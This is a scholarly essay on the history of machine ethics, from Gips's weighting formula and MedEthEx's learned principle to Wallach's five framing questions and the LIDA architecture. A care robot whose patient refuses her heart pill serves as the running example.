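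For the evaluation he gave a general formula:

*Σ wᵢ pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the amount of pleasure, happiness or other good that person *i* gets, and *wᵢ* is the weight the robot gives to that person. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. A utilitarian weights everybody equally, and someone who worries about justice might give more weight to people who are badly off. Before a robot can add anything up, it needs a list of the people affected and a number for each. Gips saw that the list was contentious, and asked whether people in terminal comas, fetuses, whales and robots belong on it. A philosopher might settle that question in advance, but the robot would still have to learn the facts of each case, such as that this patient has a daughter who lies awake worrying about the pills.

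Gips doubted that anyone could measure well-being in a way that allows adding it up across people. He saw more hope in rules, such as the ten proposed by the philosopher Bernard Gert, which include "Don't deceive" and "Keep your promise", although a programmer would have to resolve conflicts between them. He also remarked that Aristotle's ethics, in which people become good through practice, resembles the neural-network approach to AI, since both stress perception and training over abstract theory. This one-paragraph comparison is the closest he came to discussing recognition.

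Nine years later Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*. In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) recalled that he had started from the technical question of whether a machine could compute theories such as Kant's or Bentham's. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) cites *Prolegomena* for the claim that some key ethical principles seem computationally intractable because any action has essentially limitless consequences. A utilitarian robot that tried to calculate them all would run out of time, as R1D1 did.

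The 2000 paper also proposed a moral Turing test, in which an interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one performed by a human and one by a machine, with every clue to their identity removed. The machine fails if the interrogator identifies it more often than chance would allow. Allen, Varner and Zinser worried that acting like a human might be too low a standard. A more relevant limitation here is that somebody has to decide which actions are morally significant before the interrogator reads anything. If the care robot fetches a glass of water while the patient is having a stroke, the episode might be left out because fetching water doesn't look morally significant.

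Programming a moral theory was easy once people supplied the facts. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called JEREMY that carries out Bentham's moral arithmetic. The user describes each possible action and names each person it affects. For each person, the user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be, on a five-step scale, and how likely it is. JEREMY converts the first estimate to a number from 2 to −2 and the second to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total.

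Suppose a nurse asks JEREMY whether to keep urging the patient to take her pill. She estimates that the patient will very likely find this somewhat unpleasant (−1 × 0.8) and that the daughter is somewhat likely to be very pleased (2 × 0.5), so the total is 0.2. She estimates that if she drops the matter, the patient is somewhat likely to be slightly pleased and the daughter somewhat likely to be slightly displeased, so the total is zero. JEREMY recommends more urging. If the nurse forgets about the daughter, however, the totals are −0.8 for urging and 0.5 for dropping the matter, and JEREMY recommends the opposite, though its arithmetic is correct both times.

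### MedEthEx and the patient who refuses treatment

The Andersons and Armen came to prefer Ross's theory of several duties to utilitarianism, because most ethicists think utilitarianism can permit violating a person's rights for the sake of a greater total good. But Ross gives no procedure for deciding what to do when duties conflict, beyond using one's intuition. They wanted a program to learn such a procedure from cases on which ethicists agree.

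The program MedEthEx advises on a single type of dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment, and the health worker who recommended it must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's standard textbook of biomedical ethics bear on the decision: nonmaleficence (not causing harm), beneficence (here, improving the patient's quality of life), and respect for the patient's autonomy.

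A person scores both options on each duty. For nonmaleficence, −2 means the option will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented, +2 means it will probably prevent severe harm, and 0 means it will probably do neither. The scale for beneficence is similar. For autonomy, trying again always gets −1, and accepting the refusal gets +2 if the worker believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if not.

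A patient's decision is fully autonomous only if the patient sufficiently understands the illness and the consequences of refusing treatment. The patient must also be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from relatives or lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or an irrational fear.

In the first training case, a man refuses an antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs that forbid him to take medicine. The drug would almost certainly cure his infection, which will probably kill him if untreated. In the second, a patient refuses a drug because of false rumours that it is unsafe, but the drug could only relieve some symptoms of a virus that has to run its course. In the third, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he doesn't have cancer. In the fourth,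 a patient with a large benign growth on his face refuses simple surgery, apparently because he is depressed and has resigned himself to being an outcast.

| Case | Option | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Correct option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 | |
| | Accept | −2 | −2 | +2 | ✓ |
| 2. Virus | Try again | 0 | +1 | −1 | |
| | Accept | 0 | −1 | +1 | ✓ |
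| 3. Chemotherapy | Try again | +1 | +1 | −1 | ✓ |
| | Accept | −1 | −1 | +1 | |
| 4. Surgery | Try again | 0 | +2 | −1 | ✓ |
| | Accept | 0 | −2 | +1 | |

MedEthEx learned from these cases by inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules that fit all the examples labelled true and none of those labelled false. Swapping the two options in each case gave the program four false examples to go with the four true ones. It had to learn when one option, *X*, is ethically preferable to another, *Y*. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be *X*'s scores for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy minus *Y*'s. According to the principle that MedEthEx learned, *X* is preferable if at least one of these conditions holds:

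- *a* ≥ 3
- *n* ≥ −1, *b* ≥ −3 and *a* ≥ −1
- *n* ≥ 1 and *a* ≥ −2
- *b* ≥ 3 and *a* ≥ −2

For the man who refuses the antibiotic, let *X* be accepting his refusal and *Y* be trying again. Then *n* is −2 − 2 = −4, *b* is also −4, and *a* is 2 − (−1) = 3. The first condition holds, so accepting is preferable. With the options reversed, *n* and *b* are both 4 and *a* is −3, which is too low for any of the four conditions. The program therefore recommends accepting the refusal, even though the man will probably die.

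In ordinary language, the learned principle is that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either lead to some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Anderson and colleagues found this philosophically interesting because it supports Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to benefit them.

A person, not the program, judged that the man's decision was his own. That person decided that his religious belief was long-standing rather than a passing fear, and recorded this as +2. Someone else might have thought that the man was afraid and was using his religion as an excuse, and entered +1. Then *a* would fall to 2, and accepting his refusal would meet none of the four conditions. Trying again would have differences of 4, 4 and −2, which meet the third condition, so this one-point change would reverse the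 program's recommendation and the doctor would be advised to keep trying to save the man's life.

The antibiotic case is not unusual in this respect. Accepting a refusal can involve three levels of harm, three levels of lost benefit and two levels of autonomy, so the Andersons and Armen count 18 possible cases. Under the learned principle, the worker should always accept a fully autonomous refusal. The worker should accept a less than fully autonomous one in only two cases, when no harm would follow and the patient would lose at most a small benefit. So for seven of the nine combinations of harm and benefit, the autonomy score alone determines what the worker should do.

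The designers decided that this type of dilemma always involves autonomy, so they left zero off the autonomy scale. The user then decides how much autonomy is at stake. To help with this, the system's interface presents a series of questions about each duty, drawn up using ethicists' knowledge, and converts the answers into scores. Good questions could remind a busy doctor to consider whether a patient can afford the treatment, but the doctor still has to find out the answer.

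The Andersons and Armen report that four training cases were enough to produce a principle that covers the other 14. That is a small training set, but the correct answers came from their own ethicist and a book by two bioethicists, and the article reports no comparison with independent experts' judgments on the remaining cases. An ethicist could also have written out all 18 answers by hand. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, later criticised the reliance on intuitions, which can conflict, and claimed to have a better account of when to respect autonomy. They derive ethical principles from the requirement that an agent's reasons for acting be coherent, and they express instructions to a machine as conditionals. However, the machine still has to determine whether each condition is true.

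The Andersons took the same approach further in EthEl, a prototype for elder care with almost the same job as the care robot in this report. EthEl reminds a patient to take her medicine and, if she refuses, decides when to notify an overseer, usually a doctor. The overseer enters when the dose is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how many hours would pass before that harm occurred, along with similar figures for the benefit. EthEl uses these to calculate how the scores for each duty change over time, and a learned principle determines when reminding or notifying becomes preferable to doing nothing.

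This improves on MedEthEx because a person no longer has to score each decision as it arises. But the moral content still comes from figures the overseer enters before the patient has said anything. If the patient refuses because yesterday's pill made her sick, or says no in slurred speech because she is having a stroke, EthEl will treat the refusal like any other and notify the doctor when the elapsed time and the figures require it.

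### Logic, precedents and a neural network

Researchers at a 2005 symposium on machine ethics tried other methods. Allen and colleagues mention an approach to mechanising deontic logic, a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions and a tool for case-based analysis of rules. Selmer Bringsjord, Marcello Guarini and Bruce McLaren developed the best-known systems of these types.

Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, worked with Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello on a method in which people write an ethical code in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and a robot may act only if it can prove that the code permits the action. They illustrated it with two robots in an intensive care unit, one looking after a patient on life support and the other a patient who needs a very expensive painkiller. A harsh code that aims only at the best use of resources could lead the robots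 to switch off the life support and withhold the drug. The researchers stated several candidate codes in logic, along with the robots' possible actions and the value of the outcomes, and used automated reasoning to work out which codes would keep both patients safe.

This method is attractive because a proof can be checked, so hospital staff could know before switching the robots on what they will and won't do under a given code. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots similarly relies on explicit constraints. But a proof guarantees only what follows from the formulas. Somebody has to decide that the formulas should name withdrawing life support as an action, and the robot has to classify pulling a particular plug as withdrawing life support. If the plug also powers a lamp and the robot has classified its action as switching off a lamp, the proof will still be valid.

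McLaren's programs use precedents. Truth-Teller compares pairs of cases in which someone has to decide whether to tell the truth, and points out morally important similarities and differences. Given a new case in engineering ethics, SIROCCO retrieves past cases and provisions of the engineers' code of ethics that may apply, and leaves the decision to the user. McLaren built it on the observation that when an ethics board explains a ruling, it links abstract principles to particular facts, which shows what the principles mean in practice. In his tests, SIROCCO was better at predicting the relevant principles and cases than a program that searched the full text.

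Of all these systems, SIROCCO comes closest to addressing the relevance problem, because it selects the few principles that bear on a case from a large store. But a person first has to read the story and rewrite it in a restricted language of events and circumstances that the program can process. An engineer who finds faulty wiring in a client's building would have to decide that the wiring belonged in the story and the colour of the client's office did not before SIROCCO could connect the fault with the duty to protect public safety.

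Guarini, a philosopher, trained a neural network on short descriptions of one person killing another or allowing another to die. Each description listed the people involved, the act and features such as the motive or the consequences, for example that the killer acted in self-defence or that many innocent people would suffer. Guarini supplied the descriptions and labelled the training cases as morally permissible or impermissible. The trained network classified many new cases as he would have. He wanted to use it to examine moral particularism, the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles, and the network sorted the cases though no one had programmed a principle into it.

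Learning from examples did not remove the difficulty. Guarini's network could learn how much self-defence counts, but someone still had to tell it which cases involved self-defence. A witness to an actual killing sees two people struggling and perhaps a knife, and may need a long time to work out who attacked whom. Guarini's descriptions already included the answer, and they contained hardly anything irrelevant for the network to filter out.

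### In defence of a bounded domain

The designers knew that their programs were limited, and they had reasons for starting small. Anderson and colleagues argue that an adviser has to serve only a particular group of people in a limited range of circumstances, and that the public will accept it more readily than a machine that acts on its own. When the experts disagree, it can leave the decision to the user. They chose medical ethics partly because bioethicists agree with each other more than other applied ethicists do, and partly because health workers would probably have the information needed to judge whether a duty is involved in a case and how strongly. The designers were therefore relying on trained people to recognise which duties a case involved.

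One reason the Andersons and Armen gave for building an adviser first was "how to get needed data", by which they meant the information on which to base ethical judgments. They called this a problem for AI in general and noted that an adviser can simply ask its user. They recognized that this part was missing, but they saw it as a shortage of data and did not suggest that noticing what matters in a situation might itself require moral skill.

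Having people supply the facts is a sound research strategy. A machine that reasons badly from a correct description would not behave better with sharper senses, so it makes sense to find out first whether it can reason well. Anderson and colleagues argue that if nobody can make ethics computable even where the experts agree, nobody can build a machine that behaves ethically. Looking back on their programme in *Towards Moral Machines*, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) describe one of its aims as showing that ethics can be "representable and computable". MedEthEx is some evidence for that in one small domain, but it is no evidence about how hard it would be for a machine to find the relevant facts itself. The long-term goal was a machine that follows ethical principles itself, and such a machine would have no doctor to enter the scores.

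Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, compares a machine that makes explicit moral decisions with a chess program, which represents the position of the pieces, works out which moves are allowed and calculates the most promising one. The comparison fits these early systems well, and it also shows how they differ from a nurse, who has to judge which facts matter. The rules of chess determine completely which facts are relevant, so the program doesn't have to work out whether it matters that a bishop is chipped or that the opponent looks unwell. Similarly, MedEthEx's designers decided in advance which three duties it would consider and which two actions it would choose between.

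Allen and colleagues used the term "bounded morality" for what an engineer can achieve by building moral constraints into a machine. Such a machine will behave inoffensively as long as every situation it meets fits the constraints its designers foresaw. Their leading example starts with the relevant facts already supplied. They ask us to suppose that a driverless train knows there are five workers on one track and a child on the other, and then ask whether we would want the train to take this into account. Later in the article they point out that a system must be aware of possible harm to minimise it, and that skills small children pick up, such as finding their way around a room, have been the hardest for roboticists to reproduce, but they do not yet single out moral recognition as a separate problem.

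In his 2010 interview, Allen was more explicit. He said that in a closed environment with few options, designers may be able to anticipate every situation and specify the right action beforehand, but in open environments, machines "must be designed to detect ethically relevant features of the situation" and choose accordingly. For example, a robot that detects anger or sadness in the people around it should reconsider what it has just done, although it need not always change course. Allen said that, apart from a few AI projects, there was relatively little work on giving machines this kind of sensitivity. He attributed this to the newness of the field, and added that engineers prefer well-defined problems while philosophers are drawn to controversial ones.

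## How Wallach and Allen restated the problem

Wallach had raised the matter before Allen gave that interview. In 2008 he listed the difficulties of building a moral machine from an ethical theory, and he put framing the challenge first, ahead of weighing values and calculating consequences. He thought a computer might one day examine more courses of action than a person can, but that people were still better at framing a problem and working with incomplete or inaccurate information. He used "framing" in its everyday sense of working out what a problem is about.

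Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* is dated 2009, but a library review reprinted on their blog, Moral Machines (2008), gives its publication date as November 2008. In it, they concluded that working down from ethical theory is "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions", a phrase quoted in the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The reviewer thought this too pessimistic and pointed to a program by Pereira and Saptawijaya that applies the principle of double effect to trolley cases. Roughly, this principle permits causing harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as the means to it. The program shows that a machine can compute with a moral principle, but the few relevant facts in a trolley case are already stated. The reviewer discusses the book's framework in some detail and never mentions the frame problem, so at least one early reader did not see it as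 the book's main theme.

Wallach came closer to the later formulation in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), an article for general readers. He wrote that a utilitarian machine would need extensive knowledge of the world, human psychology and the effects of actions, and that the computational load would be tremendous. He added that an engineer would want to know how the machine will recognise the challenges it has to deliberate about. He expected reasoning to depend on other faculties to "help frame the essential features of any challenge", but he did not yet call any of this the frame problem.

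*A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (2010), by Wallach, Stan Franklin and Allen, mentions the frame problem by name, but only once. The paper is mainly about adapting LIDA, Franklin's model of human cognition, to moral decisions. Franklin was a computer scientist at the University of Memphis. The three list earlier attempts to program Asimov's laws of robotics, Kant's categorical imperative, Ross's duties, deontic logic, utilitarianism and the virtues, and remark that "each is susceptible to some version of the frame problem". Their references include neither McCarthy and Hayes nor Dennett. Wallach, writing alone the same year, argued that the attempt to build moral machines shows how fragmentary our models of human moral judgment are, but his argument covered the whole range of mental faculties, not framing in particular.

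By 2013 the problem had a heading of its own. Wallach (2013), in *Engineering for Responsibility*, the slides for a talk in Arizona, named "two hard problems". One is implementing norms, rules, principles or procedures for making moral judgments. The other he called "framing problems", and he spelled it out in five questions:

1. How does the system recognise that it is in an ethically significant situation?
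2. How does it tell essential from inessential information?
3. How does it estimate whether its initial information is sufficient?
4. What capabilities does it need to make a valid judgment about a complex situation?
5. How does it recognise that it has applied all the necessary considerations, or has finished working out what to do?

Sherwin Yu, a student, published a similar account in Yale Scientific, written with Wallach's help. Yu reports that Wallach called the second difficulty the "frames problem", and he includes all of the questions except the one about capabilities. The phrase "moral frame problem" does not appear in the slides, Yu's article or the 2010 paper, but it is a convenient name for what they have in common. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs complained that machine ethicists had so far concentrated on selecting the right behaviour "given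 well-formed moral problems".

### From one sentence to five questions

In the 2010 paper, the frame problem is the computational load of applying a moral theory. Wallach and colleagues explain in half a sentence that the load arises because the machine needs knowledge of human psychology and of the effects of actions, and because it is difficult to estimate whether the initial information is sufficient. Much of this is Wallach's 2009 remark about utilitarianism, extended to every theory on the list. The machine they describe is already applying Kant or Ross to a question identified as moral, and it has too much to work out.

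Wallach's 2013 questions concern an earlier stage, before the machine has recognised that anything moral is at stake. They also don't presuppose a moral theory. The 2010 sentence covers only top-down approaches, but a robot that had learned from nurses' records would need to recognise an ethically significant situation just as much as one programmed with Bentham's utilitarian calculus. The two formulations share only the issue of whether the initial information is sufficient.

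The two formulations only partly fit the problems already called the frame problem. Separating essential from inessential information is Dennett's problem with moral content added, and knowing when to stop is what Fodor called Hamlet's problem. But ignorance of human psychology is not a frame problem in any of the older senses. Dennett's R1 failed although it knew that the bomb was on the wagon, and giving R1D1 more knowledge would have made its predicament worse. More knowledge would help a robot that has never learned that people sometimes say no out of embarrassment. The question about capabilities is different again, since Wallach's example, telling a combatant from a non-combatant, depends on perceiving and classifying people correctly. That is closer to Harnad's worry about how symbols get attached to things in the world.

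So "some version of the frame problem" covers both lacking facts and failing to pick out the relevant ones. An engineer would treat these differently, because better sensors and a larger database help with the first problem and may make the second worse. Wallach had reason to list them together, since either can lead a machine to wrong someone, but answering one of his questions need not help answer the others.

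### The refusing patient and the five questions

Suppose the care robot offers the patient her heart pill at breakfast and she says "Not today."

The robot first has to recognise that something morally significant has happened. A designer could have it treat every refusal of medicine as morally significant, which would be right in this case. But that rule would miss significant events that aren't refusals, such as the patient accepting the pill and hiding it in her napkin, saying "later" three mornings running, or swallowing a tablet that belongs to the man in the next room. Widening the rule to every "no" would include her saying no to sugar in her tea. The problem is harder if, as Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011) hold in *Consciousness and Ethics*, any choice influenced by consideration for its effects on others is a moral choice. On that view, the robot is in a moral situation for most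 of the day. Even opening the curtains is a moral choice if the patient was awake all night and has only just fallen asleep. A yes-or-no alarm for ethical situations would then be on almost constantly, and it would be more useful to ask how much attention each situation deserves.

Next, the robot needs to separate essential from inessential information. The television in the corner is usually inessential, but if it is loud, the patient may have misheard, and "Not today" may be her answer to an offer to go for a walk. The time of day, the colour of the pill and the name of the nurse on duty can also become important. The colour matters, for example, if the pharmacy has switched manufacturers and the patient thinks she has the wrong drug. A designer can't write a permanent list of relevant facts, because one fact often makes another relevant.

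The robot now knows which drug she refused and what her records contain. A standard way to decide whether that is enough to act on is to compare the burden of finding out more with the harm it might prevent. Suppose the robot estimates a one-in-ten chance that the last pill made her sick, and rates a second bout of sickness at 50 units of harm and the annoyance of being asked at 1. If asking would reveal the sickness and so prevent a second bout, it would prevent 0.1 × 50 = 5 units of harm on average and cause 1, so the robot should ask. This works only because sickness was already on the robot's list of possibilities. If the list contains only forgetfulness and dislike of the taste, the calculation leaves out sickness, and the robot may conclude that it knows enough. Wallach's question about sufficiency is hard because the machine has to estimate the importance of possibilities missing from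 its list.

She answers that she doesn't like what the pills do to her. To judge whether this is an informed decision, the robot has to understand speech, tell slurred words from sleepy ones, and work out what she believes the pills do. She may have dizzy spells and know that the pills cause them, or she may think the pills are poisoning her. Wallach wrote in 2009 that robots dealing with people would have to read facial expressions and other non-verbal cues, and would need a theory of mind, an appreciation that other people have their own beliefs, desires and intentions. Without these abilities, the robot could recognize that it needs to find out whether she understands what she is refusing, but have no way to do so.

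Finally, the robot has to know when it is done. It has considered her right to decide, the danger of a missed dose and the dizziness, but not whether she is refusing because she wants to be alert for her grandson's visit, or whether the grapefruit on her tray interacts with the drug. The dose may have to be taken by ten o'clock, and that deadline would end the deliberation, but it wouldn't show that the robot had considered what it should have. Wallach's wording includes an alternative that is easier to meet, that the system has completed its determination of what to do. The robot can stop when nothing it might still discover would change its action. If every explanation it has thought of is a reason to call the nurse, it needn't decide between them. This saves a lot of work in some cases, but it still depends on which explanations the robot has thought of.

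These last two failures occur at different times, though they can look alike to an observer. A robot that misjudges whether it has enough initial information starts deliberating too early, before it has asked her anything. A robot that misjudges whether it has finished deliberating may ask all the right questions but stop before connecting her answers with what it knew.

### What three moral machines would need to find

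A utilitarian machine would compare the well-being that results from urging the patient with the well-being that results from leaving her alone. Yu points out the difficulty of deciding what counts as a result of an action and how far into the future the machine must calculate. The missed dose may raise the patient's blood pressure, which may bring the doctor, who may change the prescription, which may worry the daughter. The computational load grows quickly with each step. If each event can turn out in three ways, each action the robot considers has 59,049 possible histories ten steps ahead and almost 3.5 billion twenty steps ahead. In *On the computational complexity of ethics*, Stenseke (2024) has since studied such limits more generally, asking what kinds of moral machine are possible given what computers can and cannot do.

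The utilitarian machine has one advantage, since its theory states exactly which facts matter, namely those that affect someone's well-being. But the machine has to work out a fact's consequences to learn whether it has such an effect, much as R2D1 had to deduce each implication before it could ignore it. A utilitarian can reply that the theory is a standard for right action, not a method of deciding, and that a well-designed machine would use rules of thumb, such as leaving a competent patient alone unless missing a dose is dangerous. This rule saves the machine from calculating billions of histories, but the machine still has to find out whether this patient is competent and whether missing this dose is dangerous.

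For a Kantian machine, long chains of consequences are less of a burden. The difficulty lies in stating the principle on which it would be acting, which it must do before it can apply Kant's test. The robot's next action might be to repeat the reminder, and each of these principles describes that action:

- I will repeat a reminder when someone has not taken a pill.
- I will press a competent adult to take a drug that she has understood and refused.
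- I will keep reminding a person whose illness has confused her.

Under the first description the action looks harmless, under the second it plausibly fails to respect a person's own decision, and under the third it may be kind. The machine would make the same sounds in all three cases. The verdict depends on whether the description mentions her competence or her confusion, and Kant's test includes no instruction to look for either. A machine that always used the first kind of description could bully its patients even though all its actions passed the test.

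Wallach and colleagues' explanation of the frame problem therefore fits a Kantian machine less well than a utilitarian one. The Kantian machine needs knowledge of human psychology to tell whether the patient understands, and some knowledge of the world to imagine everyone acting on its principle. But it typically fails because of a bad description, which can happen without much computation.

Ross's duties give a machine more guidance about where to look. Ross listed seven, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, helping others and not harming them. With four possible actions, there are only 28 combinations of an action and a duty to check, but each may require an open-ended search. To find out whether it has a duty to keep a promise, the robot has to discover that someone told the daughter last month that her mother would take the pills, which nothing in the room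 shows. It also has to know whether the daughter has since released them from the promise, perhaps in a remark about letting her mother decide for herself. The duty to make up for past wrongs applies only if somebody wronged the patient, for instance by giving her the wrong dose on Sunday. MedEthEx avoided these searches because people supplied both the duties and the scores.

All three machines have to search, one for effects on well-being, one for a fair description of the action, and one for facts that bring a duty into force. The 2010 sentence is right that no theory avoids the difficulty, but it is too brief to show how much the difficulty differs between theories.

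This also means that the two hard problems are partly connected. The machine needs a standard to tell essential from inessential information, and that standard comes from the norms it follows. A promise to the daughter matters in itself to a Rossian, but to a utilitarian it matters only if breaking it will upset someone or undermine trust. In an interview in the 2010 collection *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, Allen remarked that there is a surprising amount of agreement about practical ethics. Utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists can all agree that it is wrong to stab the stranger sitting next to you on the train. But he added that there is plenty of room to disagree about what counts as harm. If two people disagree on whether waking a patient for her medicine harms her, they will also disagree on whether a robot that wakes her has missed something.

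### Operational and functional morality

Wallach's five questions apply to some machines more than others. He and Allen distinguished operational from functional morality by how much of the moral decision-making designers can do in advance. According to Yu, Wallach places all technology on a continuum with two dimensions, autonomy (what the technology has the power to do) and ethical sensitivity (which inputs it can use in deciding). A hammer has neither. A thermostat is sensitive to temperature and can turn on a furnace or a fan, but it has no morality of its own.

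A machine has operational morality when the moral significance of what it does lies entirely with the people who design and use it. Its designers can anticipate the situations it will meet and program the appropriate response to each. It has functional morality when it has to assess the situation and make a moral judgment itself, without direct instructions. According to Wallach and colleagues, a system needs functional morality once engineers can no longer predict what it will do in new situations, because it then needs some way to evaluate whether the available actions are safe, appropriate and acceptable. The distinction does not depend on consciousness or free will, and Wallach allowed for many gradations between the two.

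Yu's example of operational morality is a robot caregiver whose elderly patient refuses to take medication. The designers can foresee the refusal, and because the robot's autonomy and sensitivity are limited, they can program what it should do. The patient who refuses medication therefore seems to pose no framing problem.

Whether that is right depends on what one means by foreseeing a situation. Designers can foresee that a patient might refuse her medicine, and EthEl shows that they can program a reasonable response. But they cannot list in advance everything a refusal might mean, or every way a patient might come to harm over her medicine without refusing anything. If the robot only has to report every refusal to a nurse, operational morality is enough, because the nurse recognises what each refusal means. If we expect the robot to respond differently to a considered refusal, a confused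 one and the first sign of a stroke, it needs functional morality, and Wallach's five questions apply.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a related objection, that Wallach and Allen took the need for autonomy too much for granted. The reviewer points out that a lift is in effect a driverless train, but nobody worries about trolley problems in lifts because the enclosed shaft keeps people off the track. Designers could often build similar safeguards into care robots. For example, a dispenser that stays locked until the next dose is due prevents an overdose without recognising anything. The reviewer also recommends keeping people in control, as surgeons are when they operate with robots, and doubts that general human ethics is the best model for special-purpose machines.

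This is a good objection to building moral judgment into machines that don't need it, but it is less convincing for a robot that talks to patients in their bedrooms, where designers can't isolate the hazards. Wallach and Allen report that engineers often think a robot in a difficult situation should just stop and wait for a person to resolve it. This doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because the robot must first recognise that the situation is difficult, which is a version of the first of the five questions. For example, a patient who calmly agrees to take a pill she has already taken gives the robot no reason to stop.

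The 2011 definition of functional morality also has a gap. A machine might evaluate its options perfectly whenever it began an evaluation, yet fail to begin one when the patient's speech became slurred. Wallach and Allen's earlier book, *Moral Machines*, is better on this point because it describes moral agents as monitoring their own behaviour in light of the harm it may do and the duties they may neglect. An agent can hardly monitor for neglected duties unless it notices when it has one. Later writers made this requirement explicit. According to the overview of Misselhorn's chapter, an artificial moral agent is an AI system that can recognise what is morally relevant in a situation and use it to guide its actions.

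### Three problems under one name

The 2010 paper contains a modest standard for judging a solution to Wallach's version of the problem, though it presents the standard only as the aim of a moral agent built on LIDA, not as a solution to the frame problem. The agent should use "as much ethically relevant information as possible" before it has to act. This does not require that a thinker never miss anything relevant, a demand that Dietrich and Fields attributed to Fodor. But the amount of information is not quite the right measure, because a robot that registered twenty minor facts about the patient's preferences and missed her drooping face would have done worse than one that registered only the face.

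Failure at Wallach's problem is also harder to detect than failure at the earlier ones. Anyone can check that McCarthy and Hayes's premises do not entail that the telephone call goes through, and the bomb explodes when R1 overlooks it. But suppose the care robot wears down an anxious patient with reminders until she takes her pill. Her blood pressure is good, the record shows a dose taken on time, and no one complains. To see that the robot missed something, an observer has to make the moral judgment that her reluctance deserved an answer, so the people who assess such a machine need the same ability they are testing for.

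| | McCarthy and Hayes, 1969 | Dennett, 1984 | Wallach, 2010–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be found | An economical way to state what each action leaves unchanged | The few known facts that bear on a plan, without examining all the others | Whether a situation is morally significant, which of its features count, and whether the machine knows enough to judge |
| What counts as failure | An obvious conclusion does not follow from the premises, or follows only with a mass of frame axioms | The robot overlooks the fact that matters, or is still sorting facts when time runs out | The machine treats a moral situation as routine, leaves out a feature that should have counted, or stops considering too soon |
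| Example | The proof about the telephone call cannot show that the telephone is still there | R1 pulls out the bomb with its battery; R1D1 and R2D1 never get that far | The care robot treats a frightened refusal as a failed delivery |
| What would count as a solution | A systematic method that yields all the facts about non-change from a description of the changes | A design that ignores most of what it knows and still acts sensibly in time | A machine that picks out what matters morally, in time to act on it, in situations its designers did not foresee |

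## The LIDA proposal for selecting what matters

In their 2010 paper, Wallach, Franklin and Allen argued that an agent could make many moral decisions with the mechanisms it uses for all its other decisions, rather than with a separate moral faculty, and they described how this might work in LIDA. They wanted the agent to use as much ethically relevant information as time allows, though they did not expect it to be a perfect utilitarian or Kantian. This aim makes attention at least as important as reasoning.

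LIDA is a computational version of global workspace theory, which the neuropsychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that run at the same time, mostly unconsciously and largely in isolation. Schwitzgebel's *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026) gives the example of the process that turns sounds into recognisable speech when we hear a familiar language. Groups of these processes compete for access to a "global workspace", which broadcasts the winners' information to all the others, and any process that can use the information responds. Baars proposed the theory to explain consciousness. Schwitzgebel denies that it settles whether a machine could be conscious, but a machine organised in this way might select relevant facts well whether or not it was conscious.

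### One cycle at the bedside

A LIDA agent repeats a cycle of sensing, attending and acting. Wallach and colleagues estimate that in people each cycle takes about 300 milliseconds and that five to ten occur every second because they overlap. Suppose the care robot runs on LIDA and its patient has just said "Not today."

Feature detectors first pick out simple things such as edges and sounds and pass them to perceptual memory, a network of nodes that stand for objects, people, categories, actions and feelings. Each node has a base-level activation, which measures how useful it has been in the past, and a current activation, which depends on its relevance now. If the sum of the two is above a threshold, the node becomes part of what the agent perceives. The robot might recognise the pill, the patient and a refusal in this way. If it has no node for slurred speech, it will probably miss the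 slurring. Wallach and colleagues admit that creating nodes for new phenomena is a particularly difficult problem.

The percept then enters working memory and calls up memories of related events, such as the patient being sick after yesterday's pill. Small single-purpose programs called codelets combine the percept, the memories and whatever remains of the previous model into a new model of the situation.

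That model may contain too much to consider at once, so each attention codelet searches it for a particular kind of content. Codelets that find related content form a coalition. One coalition might contain the overdue dose and the ten o'clock deadline, and another the refusal and yesterday's sickness. LIDA then broadcasts the content of the coalition with the most activation to the whole system.

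The main recipient is procedural memory, which stores templates for actions. Each template has a context, an action and an expected result. The template for repeating the reminder may fit best if the deadline wins, while one for asking the patient how she feels may fit better if the sickness wins. The agent chooses one action and carries it out. In emergencies, a learned alarm triggers an action without waiting for the competition, much as a driver may brake while only just becoming aware that a car has cut in.

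Unlike R2D1, a LIDA agent never makes a list of things to ignore. Memories that nothing calls up stay out of the model, and content outside the winning coalition does not reach the templates in that cycle. Dennett asked for this kind of design, but whether it ignores the right things depends on the activations.

### Feelings as weights

Feelings supply much of that activation. LIDA represents each feeling as a node that is always positive or always negative, and the node's current activation measures the feeling's strength. A feeling that belongs to a coalition helps it compete. Suppose the deadline coalition has an activation of 0.6 and the sickness coalition 0.5. If the robot recognises distress in the patient's voice, and this raises the sickness coalition's activation to 0.7, the robot will attend to the sickness instead of the deadline. The feeling can also strengthen any action template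 whose context includes it. It makes the agent learn more from the episode too, although a very strong feeling interferes with learning.

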